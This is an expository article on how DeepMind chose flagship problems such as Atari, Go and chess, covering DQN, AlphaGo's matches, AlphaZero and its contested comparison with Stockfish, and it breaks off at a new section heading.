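# DeepMind's flagship science projects as institutional strategy, from AlphaGo to AlphaFold

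## DeepMind before AlphaGo and how it chose its problems

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google has owned since 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The public knows it for narrower systems. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In April 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other large AI research team, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. By December 2026 the AlphaFold team no longer existed as a unit, and Hassabis had moved from chief executive to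 chairman.

DeepMind picked a few famous problems, each with a test of success that outsiders could check, and put a dedicated team on each. AlphaGo and AlphaFold both came out of this approach. A long-standing scientific problem of this sort is called a grand challenge. A flagship project is one that a laboratory takes on partly because people outside the field will notice and believe a success.

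### A plan in two steps

Hassabis was 34 when he first mentioned DeepMind in public, at a conference near San Francisco in August 2010. He had been a chess prodigy, run a video-game studio and earned a doctorate in neuroscience. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation by Hodson, describes the talk. Hassabis told the audience that researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand and had tried to copy the brain's physical wiring. As a middle course, he proposed borrowing the brain's general methods of handling information, such as replaying experiences during sleep. He had spent a year seeking the invitation, mainly for the chance of a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

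Accounts of what the founders meant by AGI differ slightly. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026) describes their aim as software that could at least match people at typical cognitive tasks. Hassabis's own definition is stricter. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google executive, he says he has always defined AGI as having "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". As one test, he suggests training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Under either definition, a program that only plays Go is narrow AI, a system for one kind of task.

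DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. According to Hodson, the wording had not changed between 2010 and 2019. Taken literally, the mission puts AGI before the sciences. AlphaFold does not fit that order, because it answered a question in biology when AGI had not yet been built. People who have watched the laboratory closely still disagree about whether DeepMind started the second step early or used the science as practice, or advertising, for building AGI.

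### What Google bought in 2014

Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 but would not give the price. The news site Re/code put it at $400 million, a figure repeated in Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014). AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. The Guardian first printed $400 million (£242 million), then changed its story to £400 million ($650 million), the figure also given in City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. Five years later Hodson wrote $600 million. Since 400 million appears in both dollars and pounds, somebody may have confused the currencies early on, but no published account settles it.

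DeepMind had little business for Google to value. Its website was a single page, which, according to Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014), mentioned simulations, e-commerce and games as uses for the company's learning algorithms. Re/code's sources called the deal largely a purchase of talent and said that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had led it himself. The best public evidence of what that talent could do was a month-old paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which described a program that learned seven video games from the picture on the screen. The program beat every earlier method on six games and an expert human player on three.

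City AM reported that DeepMind would stay in London, answer to the senior Google engineer Jeff Dean, and perhaps one day contribute to the search engine. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control, and the two sides argued over the terms for years.

### Neural networks, reinforcement learning and tree search

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel on a screen, say), pass through several layers of simple arithmetic, and come out as an answer. The weights start at random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a computer compares each answer with a better one, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. It repeats this millions of times, without programmers specifying what each layer should detect.

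Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without giving it the right answers. The program acts, its situation changes, and it occasionally receives a reward, such as points in a game. The hard part is working out which action earned the reward, because that action may have come thousands of steps earlier.

Tree search is the older technique and requires no learning. The program lists every legal move from the present position, then every reply to each, and so on, forming a tree of possible sequences. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and picks the move that leads to the best outcome the opponent cannot prevent. The tree grows so quickly that, if each turn offers 30 moves, there are 729 million possible sequences after six turns. A program that searches therefore has to be extremely fast or have a way to identify branches it can ignore.

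### What makes a good problem

Hassabis has explained several times how the laboratory picks its targets. The most compact version is a slide listing three conditions in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024).

1. The problem has a "massive combinatorial search space", meaning that choices multiply until nobody could try them all. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a typical protein could in principle fold into something like 10^300 shapes.
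2. There is a clear objective function, a number that a computer can try to push up or down. In a game this is the score or the win. In a physical system it might be energy.
3. There is plenty of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator that can generate it, or both.

These conditions are what one particular method needs. The program learns from the data which possibilities are plausible, then searches only those, using the objective to measure its progress. If the space is small enough to search by brute force, the learning adds little.

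In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis adds a preference for "root node" problems, whose solutions open whole new branches of research. This preference concerns how much the answer will matter, and so in practice how many people will hear about it, rather than whether the method will work. One of the technical conditions, a clear numerical objective, also lets outsiders see who won, so a laboratory that chose its problems purely on technical grounds would still get unusually good publicity.

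These statements date from 2024 and 2026, after the famous successes, and may make the decisions seem more orderly than they were at the time. The conditions also leave out a good deal of science, as Hassabis and Manyika discuss. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and no objective function measures how good a question is.

### The Atari games as a test case

The early Atari work led to a paper in the journal *Nature* in February 2015. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, tested a program called the deep Q-network, or DQN, on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. DQN received the screen image, the score, the number of lives left and the number of actions available, but no information about what each action did.

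The network looks at the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and produces one number for each possible joystick action. That number, written Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow if the player takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays well from then on. After each move the program has slightly better information than before, because it has seen the reward *r* and the next situation *s′*. It can therefore compute a target:

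target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here the maximum is over the actions *a′* available next, and γ, which the researchers set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose a move earns 1 point and the best next action has an estimated value of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had estimated 5 for the first move, training adjusts its weights to raise that estimate slightly. Over many repetitions, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the rewards they led to.

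Earlier attempts to combine this procedure with neural networks had tended to be unstable, and the team used two techniques to stabilize it. The first was experience replay. The program stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them, so it did not learn from long runs of nearly identical frames. This resembles the brain's replay during sleep, which Hassabis had discussed in 2010, and *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that performance deteriorated severely without experience replay. The second was to compute the training targets with a frozen copy of the network, which the program updated only occasionally, because otherwise each adjustment to the network would also move its target.

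Atari meets two of the three conditions almost perfectly, since the score is the objective and the emulator, software that imitates the old console, is the simulator. The emulator made it easy to generate long stretches of play. DQN trained on 50 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play, while the professional games tester whom the team used for comparison had about two hours of practice. The space of possibilities is large too. DQN chose an action 15 times a second, so even in a game with only four actions, ten seconds of play allow about 10^90 different sequences. But DQN did not search that space in the way Hassabis later described. It chose whichever action had the highest estimated value for what was on the screen, without looking ahead. DeepMind combined a learned model with search only when it worked on Go.

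DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 it met the researchers' threshold for human-level play, which was 75 per cent of the human tester's score, measured from a baseline of random play. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-term planning. A beginner pressing buttons at random hardly ever scores in such a game, and without a score it has nothing to learn from. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, success across 57 Atari games came in a 2020 paper.

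Mnih and colleagues presented the work as a step towards "general artificial intelligence", but only the learning procedure was general. They used the same design and settings for every game, though they had picked the settings by informal trials on five of the games. They trained a new network for each game, so the network that had mastered Pong had no training in Boxing. Showing that one procedure could learn many tasks separately was new and impressive, but it fell well short of building a single system that could do them all.

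### Deep Blue, and why a laboratory needs a showcase

IBM had used a game this way before DeepMind. In May 1997 its computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in front of the world's press. IBM's customers had no use for a chess machine, but the match advertised the power of its computers better than a specification could. Everybody recognised the game, the opponent was the best human player, and newspapers could print the final score. Deep Blue won through very fast tree search and hand-coded chess knowledge, and it could only play chess. Hassabis was in Japan that summer and, according to Hodson, told a master of board games that he would one day build a program to beat the best human at Go.

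IBM had computers to sell whether or not Deep Blue led to anything else, but DeepMind's stated product was AGI, which might be decades away and which nobody could inspect half-finished. DeepMind needed something to show in the meantime. Unlike IBM with its chess match, it also needed people to take the result as evidence about a general method.

DeepMind's most pressing audience was its owner, Alphabet, which is also Google's parent. In 2017 DeepMind billed other companies in the Alphabet group £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. Alphabet's finance chief had already targeted other loss-making subsidiaries. Hodson, who spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, describes the careful unveiling of each advance as partly a strategy of "managing up". Hassabis declined to be interviewed for the article, so this view comes from people around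 him, but DeepMind's financial accounts make it plausible.

Recruits also wanted proof, because a researcher with offers from Facebook and a university could not judge how near DeepMind was to AGI but could read a paper in *Nature*. DeepMind needed a lot of trust from the wider public too, since it said it was building a machine with every human ability. When Kumaran and Hassabis announced the Atari result on Google's research blog, they wrote for more than one of these audiences. They imagined asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and a few lines later they hoped for discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics.

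A flagship project could therefore help DeepMind's reputation, its recruiting, its bargaining power with Google and its progress towards AGI, and each benefit needs separate evidence. For reputation, the evidence is whether outside experts still credit a result after they have had time to check it. For recruiting, it is whether good people joined because of the projects and whether they stayed. For bargaining power, it is what Google granted that it would otherwise have refused. Progress towards AGI is the hardest to judge, because a team can succeed at one problem either with a method that carries over to others or with years of work that fits only that problem, and the two look much the same at first.

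## AlphaGo and the 2016 match against Lee Sedol

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Strong players assumed computers would play it badly for years. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional, and seven weeks later it had also beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history.

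### Why Go resisted computers

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a complete search would cover around 250^150, or 10^360, sequences. The same calculation for chess, with 35 choices and 80 moves, gives about 10^124. Neither game can be searched completely, so the number of sequences alone cannot explain why a computer beat the world champion at chess in 1997 but not at Go.

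Chess programs could stop the search early because even a crude score works fairly well: a player who is a queen ahead is usually winning. In Go, every stone is worth the same, and whether a group is strong or doomed may depend on something on the far side of the board. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess", in a passage quoted in the Wikipedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

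Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs scored a position by quickly playing the game out from it thousands of times, with more or less plausible moves, and counting the share of wins. Go programmers call each quick game a rollout, and the method of using the results to grow a search tree Monte Carlo tree search. David Silver, a university friend of Hassabis who later led the AlphaGo team, had co-written one such program, MoGo. According to Fast Company Middle East, in 2008 it became the first program to beat a professional, though with a handicap in its favour. By 2015 the best programs played like strong amateurs.

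### Three networks

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the three stages of training the networks.

The team first trained a policy network to imitate human players. A policy network takes a board position *s* and gives every legal move *a* a probability, written p(a|s). The team trained this 13-layer network on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet Go server, adjusting the weights to make the human's move more probable. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The finished network picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. Besides the stones themselves, its input included facts supplied by the programmers, such as how many stones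 a move would capture. With only the board and the recent moves as input, accuracy was 55.7 per cent, so the extra facts helped little by this measure.

Predicting what a good amateur would do is a different aim from winning. In the second stage the team copied the network and improved the copy by self-play, which means reinforcement learning against versions of itself. The current network played against a randomly chosen earlier version. At the end of each game the program recorded *z*, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and changed the weights by an amount proportional to

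z × (the change in weights that makes the chosen move more probable)

for every move of the game. A win made all the winner's moves a little more likely in future, including the poor ones, and a loss made all the loser's moves less likely. Over 1.28 million games the poor moves turn up in more losses than wins, and the errors average out. After a single day of this the new network beat the imitator in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead at all, it won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, the strongest free Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

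The third stage produced a value network, which gave AlphaGo a quick way to score a position, something Go programs had always lacked. The network rates a position with a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The team first trained it on whole human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game instead of evaluating the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then used the self-play network to generate 30 million games and trained the value network on just one position from each. This made the two errors nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

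### How the search picks a move

During a match AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. In each simulation it starts from the present position and works down the tree, and at every step takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of all earlier simulations that passed through the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total visits" counts the visits to all moves available at that point, and *c* is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set at 5. The bonus *u* is large for moves that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

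Suppose that after 100 simulations AlphaGo has tried only two moves. Move A looks natural and has done well, slightly better than move B, which looks less natural.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 90 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 91 = 0.22 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.10 × 10 / 11 = 0.45 | 0.55 |

The next simulation tries B despite its lower average, because B has been tried only ten times. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position in two ways and takes the mean. If the value network returns −0.6 and a rollout ends in a loss, scored as −1, the result is −0.8, and B's average falls from 0.10 to 0.02. B's total is now about 0.44, still just above A's, so the search tries B again. A second result of −0.8 lowers B's total to 0.34, and the search returns to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it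 has visited most often, since a high average from a few visits may be luck.

The probabilities P came from the network trained to imitate humans. The self-play network was the stronger player, but the search did worse with it. The team wrote that this was presumably because humans spread their attention over several promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on one. Self-play therefore influenced the published version of AlphaGo only through the value network, and human games still determined which moves the search looked at first. DeepMind's later program AlphaGo Zero did not use human games.

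AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on one machine at five seconds a move. It could beat all of them using the value network without rollouts, but it played much better with both than with either alone. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that most of the parts were fairly standard and would be familiar to her students. DeepMind combined them and added a usable value network and a great deal of computing power. The version that played humans ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

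### Fan Hui, behind closed doors

AlphaGo's first human opponent was Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional (the second-lowest of nine professional ranks) who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in formal games played between 5 and 9 October 2015. Fan won two of the five quicker, informal games they also played, making the overall score 8–2. Under terms agreed beforehand, only the formal games counted. The *Nature* paper reports the 5–0 score in its abstract and the informal result in its methods section.

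DeepMind kept the match secret for three and a half months, until *Nature* published the paper. The team had submitted it on 11 November, and *Nature* accepted it on 5 January. Because of the secrecy, DeepMind would have had little to explain if Fan had won. The delay also gave the team time to improve the program before the public knew it existed. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the *Nature* program version 13 and the one that played in Seoul version 18.

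Experts who saw the Fan Hui games found mistakes in them, and Fan, the European champion, was far below the top players. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian specialist in game-playing programs, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without experience and expected Lee to beat it. Lee also predicted that he would win by a landslide.

### A match planned for an audience

Facebook was also working on Go. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described Darkforest, a program that, like AlphaGo, combined a move-predicting network with tree search. It reached a stable 5-dan amateur rank online and came third in a computer tournament in January 2016. It was about as strong as the best existing programs, and so much weaker than AlphaGo.

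Shortly before midnight California time on 26 January, Mark Zuckerberg posted that Facebook was "getting close" to winning at Go. Guarino, in *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win at the Ancient Game*, puts Google's announcement about twelve hours later and calls the post a pre-emptive strike. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* cited a source who said that people on Facebook's AI team knew the announcement was coming, and suggested that Facebook had rushed out an update to its paper, with typing errors. The evidence that Zuckerberg himself knew is second-hand, but the timing is hard to attribute to chance. Neither company could sell the game itself, but Guarino reports that at Google's press conference the head of the AlphaGo programming team named product recommendations as a likely first use.

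DeepMind revealed the match with Lee in the same announcement, which gave the press six weeks to build it up. It offered a $1 million prize, which if AlphaGo won would go to UNICEF, other charities and Go organisations. Lee would receive $150,000 for playing and $20,000 for each win. The match took place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, in a country where Lee was a national hero and newspapers cover Go as a sport. DeepMind streamed every game with English commentary. American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016) described this official broadcast as being for a wide audience and a separate one as being for strong players. Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman, spoke at the press conference before the first game, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attended the third.

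Greg Kohs's 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* shows the team's preparations and its control room during the games, so DeepMind must have let the film crew in before it knew whether it would win. That was a gamble, because if the program was not ready, DeepMind would find out by losing in front of the cameras, Google's leaders and the Korean press.

### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March, and Hassabis posted that the team had "landed it on the moon". The program won the next two games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a final score of 4–1. The Korea Baduk Association, South Korea's Go federation, gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank.

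On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where commentators agreed that no human would have put one. Some spectators wondered whether Aja Huang, the DeepMind scientist who placed the stones for the program, had made a mistake. Lee was outside smoking, and when he returned he spent more than twelve minutes on his reply. The engineers found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

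That estimate is P in the selection rule, and such a low value means the search needs many simulations before it tries the move. Suppose that, under the published settings, the more natural moves have settled at a total of about 0.2. An untried move with P = 0.0001 then gets its first visit after roughly 160,000 simulations, because 5 × 0.0001 × √160,000 = 0.2. AlphaGo had time for this, since it evaluated some 60,000 positions a second and had two hours for the game. After the first visit, it kept finding good results from the move, and these outweighed the low P, which reflected human habits. Move 37 is good evidence that the system could go beyond the games it had learned from.

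People have claimed more for the move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," Lee said, a remark that Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* displays prominently. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win. Commentary from the time gives this less support. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called the move "rare and intriguing" but thought Lee's answer was exquisite, and judged that the lead changed hands several times afterwards. One of the engineers in the documentary says that to the team AlphaGo is obviously just a very simple computer program, and Dean basically agrees. Hassabis rates the creativity less highly than some admirers do, and says that real invention would mean coming up with a game as good as Go.

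Lee had already lost the match when he changed his approach in the fourth game. He took territory round the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, so that one large fight would decide the game instead of many small gains. At move 78 he wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's position. The Chinese champion Gu Li called it a divine move and admitted he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo had not foreseen it either. It put its chances of winning at 70 per cent on the next move, and that estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of bad moves and later resigned.

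Google DeepMind puts the odds against a human playing move 78 at 10,000 to 1 as well. The Go writer David Ormerod, who commented before any analysis of the game was available, blamed a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. The search saves time by spending few visits on unlikely replies, so if one of them is the refutation, the program detects it too late. If he was right, the same mechanism was involved in moves 37 and 78, because a low P delays the search in finding the program's own good moves and can also hide the opponent's dangerous ones.

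The game shows that a program can be stronger than every human on average and still badly misjudge a particular position, with high confidence and no outward sign of trouble. Because AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of margin, onlookers found it hard to tell a mistake from a plan. During the fifth game, Hassabis called one of its early moves a "bad mistake". After AlphaGo won, his match blog, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), acknowledged that it "could have been a creative and effective new move".

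### How many people watched

Google DeepMind's website and Hassabis's anniversary essay both put the match's audience at more than 200 million people, but the figures published closer to the time are lower.

The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* recorded a peak of 99,896 viewers on YouTube during the first game. That figure covers one channel at one moment, and most of the audience was in Asia, watching on television or local websites. When the match ended, Google wrote that "tens of millions" had watched live streams in China, and that a hashtag about the match had drawn 200 million page views on Weibo, a Chinese social network. By May 2017, Google put the number of online viewers in China at 60 million.

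The number 200 million appeared in March 2016 as a count of page views, and one person can generate dozens of those. Careless copying may have turned it into a count of people, or DeepMind may have had unpublished figures from broadcasters. But if 60 million people watched in China and all of South Korea's roughly 51 million inhabitants watched too, the total would still be about 90 million short of 200 million. There is good evidence for an audience in the high tens of millions, which would be very large for a scientific demonstration.

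Business Insider reported that more than 200 media titles had covered the *Nature* paper. According to The Verge's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, a Google representative told Hassabis on the morning after the first game that over 3,300 articles about him had appeared in Korean overnight. DeepMind had been little known outside its field but was now famous in East Asia, and it had paid only for a hotel, some computing and a prize that it gave to charity.

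### South Korea's money and China's silence

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the South Korean government said it would put 1 trillion won (about $860 million) into AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had its "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials must have had much of the programme ready, because two days is too little time to draw up a five-year plan. The match explains the plan's timing and publicity, and perhaps the size of the sum, better than it explains why there was a plan at all.

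In May 2017, AlphaGo played the world's top-ranked player, 19-year-old Ke Jie, at Wuzhen in China's Zhejiang province. Sixth Tone reported that Ke would receive $1.5 million if he won, but he lost all three games. Hardly anyone in China saw the match live, because state television and the video site Youku did not carry it and the authorities blocked online broadcasts. Fans followed the moves on websites that copied them onto a virtual board. Although Ke's press conference was packed, newspapers reported his first defeat only briefly and did not mention Google, whose search engine China blocks.

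The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularized the idea that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. In 1957, the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened the United States into spending heavily on science and founding NASA. The main evidence for the comparison is a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, which the Chinese government published in July 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie.

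The Wuzhen match came only two months before China's national AI plan of July 2017, too late to have caused it. The government also kept the match off the air, and it would probably have broadcast it if it had wanted to use a defeat to rouse the nation, though the censors may have been worried about Google rather than AI. The Seoul match is a more likely cause, because millions in China saw it and it left 16 months for drafting. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee's loss had made a deep impression on politicians and had helped to bring in money. But the State Council had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, and a three-year AI plan followed in May 2016. The phrase "Sputnik moment" therefore seems to overstate the match's effect. Sputnik led the United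 States to build institutions it had not planned, whereas the match seems to have raised the priority of work already under way in China.

### Ten years later

In his March 2026 anniversary essay, Hassabis describes the match as the start of the modern era in AI and writes that he knew from the moment of victory that the technology was ready for science. He was more cautious with reporters in Seoul. *Google's Artificial Intelligence Project May Start Playing Video Games* (Groden, 2016) quotes him calling games a testbed for algorithms, and he named StarCraft, a computer game in which players see only part of the map, as a possible next step. DeepMind did go on to both StarCraft and proteins, but the direct path from Go to biology is clearer in the 2026 essay than it was to listeners in 2016.

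The essay includes a statement from Lee, who calls AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future". Lee retired from professional play in 2019 and now teaches at UNIST, a South Korean university. He spent much of 2026 speaking about the match on stage. *From Confrontation to Cooperation* (Park, 2026) reports that in March, ten years after he played against AlphaGo, he appeared with the AI company Enhans as a collaborator. *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (Yeon, 2026) reports that by August he was describing himself as someone who had lost his job to AI and telling his audience not to panic.

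In July 2026, a publisher of school mathematics books and a business newspaper staged another match between a human and a Go program (Jeong, 2026, *Ten Years after AlphaGo*). Shin Jinseo, the world number one, lost the first of three games to the program KataGo in 245 moves (Yi, 2026, *Ten Years after Lee Sedol*).

Professionals now train with such programs, and Lee thinks this has made them much better. Jang's *AI Advances after AlphaGo* (2026) reports that Lee told an audience in September that the gap between himself and Shin was like that between heaven and earth. In July, he said that the best players had learned the most from the programs and had pulled further ahead of everyone else, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026).

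## AlphaZero and its successors, and the claim of generality

AlphaGo learned first from human games, so it was unclear how much of its strength came from them. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. AlphaZero followed in December and applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards algorithms that reach superhuman performance in the hardest domains "with no human input". This claim about a general learning method is harder to check than a claim to have the best Go program.

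### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network where AlphaGo had separate ones for moves and positions. The network takes the stones on the board and the recent history of the game, and returns a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a value, v, on the same scale from −1 to +1 as AlphaGo's value network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop that improves this network.

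1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of the tree search, choosing branches much as AlphaGo did but scoring new positions with v alone, without rollouts. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second list of probabilities, **π**.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. For every position in the game the program stores **π** and the result z, again +1 or −1, from the point of view of the player to move.
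3. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves towards **π** and v moves towards z. If the new network wins more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the best one so far, it generates the next 25,000 games.

The loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. Looking ahead corrects some of the network's initial estimates, training builds those corrections into the network, and the next search starts from better estimates.

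Training tries to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 in a game that the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. If the search split its visits between two moves 70 to 30, a network that rated the moves equally would score 0.69 on this term, and one that gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.61, the lowest possible. In the third term, θ is all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001). This term discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

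### What the 100–0 result measured

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, although that version had taken months to train. After 72 hours AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

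The team had also redesigned the network, so the score does not isolate the effect of dropping human games. The team measured the redesign separately in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. A newer type of network added more than 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

Two other comparisons are better evidence. In the first, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught player, but the self-taught player surpassed it in playing strength within a day. In the second, a larger self-taught version, trained in a separate run of 40 days and 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm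 and type of network as the self-taught version but had started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. In Go, human examples were unnecessary and may have held the program back.

Search contributed more to the program's strength than descriptions of it as pure learning suggest. The network trained for 40 days rated 5,185 Elo with search but 3,055 without it, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The program also learned Go in a different order from humans. It learned ladders, long chases across the board that beginners meet in their first lessons, only late in training.

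### Two matches against Stockfish

Chess already had superhuman programs. The best known was Stockfish, free software that scored positions using rules written and tuned by people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and, after nine hours, beat it over 100 games with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

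In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected the reactions of grandmasters at a London tournament that week. Sergey Karjakin said he would pay perhaps $100,000 for access to the program. Hikaru Nakamura gave the result little credibility because he believed AlphaZero had run on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, had more specific complaints. Stockfish is designed to vary the time it spends on each move, but the match fixed this at one minute. The version used was a year old, and it ran more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, with far too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

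DeepMind played a new match for the version of the paper published in *Science* a year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues.

| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processor | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
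| Stockfish's memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8, with extra games against a January 2018 version |
| Opening book | None | In extra games only |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

The chess news site ChessBase said the new conditions had resolved the complaints and called the result roughly the same. AlphaZero clearly won again, including in the extra games. But the share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent, as Romstad had predicted, and AlphaZero's lead, calculated from the scores with the Elo formula, fell from about 100 points to about 52. Longer games may explain some of that change, since strong programs make fewer mistakes when they have more time.

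The dispute over hardware is harder to settle. Nakamura was wrong that AlphaZero played on a supercomputer. It played on one machine with four TPUs, each of which DeepMind (2018) compared to a commercially available graphics card. Stockfish could not use such chips, so no machine would have been fair to both programs. The team's best answer was to cut AlphaZero's thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's, and AlphaZero still won. Training, however, did use computing power on the scale of a supercomputer. Romstad called the "four hours" of training highly misleading, and with 5,000 TPUs generating the games, four hours comes to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

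AlphaZero's method was as good as DeepMind had said, but its lead lasted only a few years. DeepMind never released the program, and ChessBase counted only 210 published games out of the 1,000, so outsiders tested the method by rebuilding it. Volunteers pooled their computers to train Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish by 17 wins to 12 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in April 2020. Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network to their fast conventional search, and their program has won the championship's main event ever since.

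### What "general" meant

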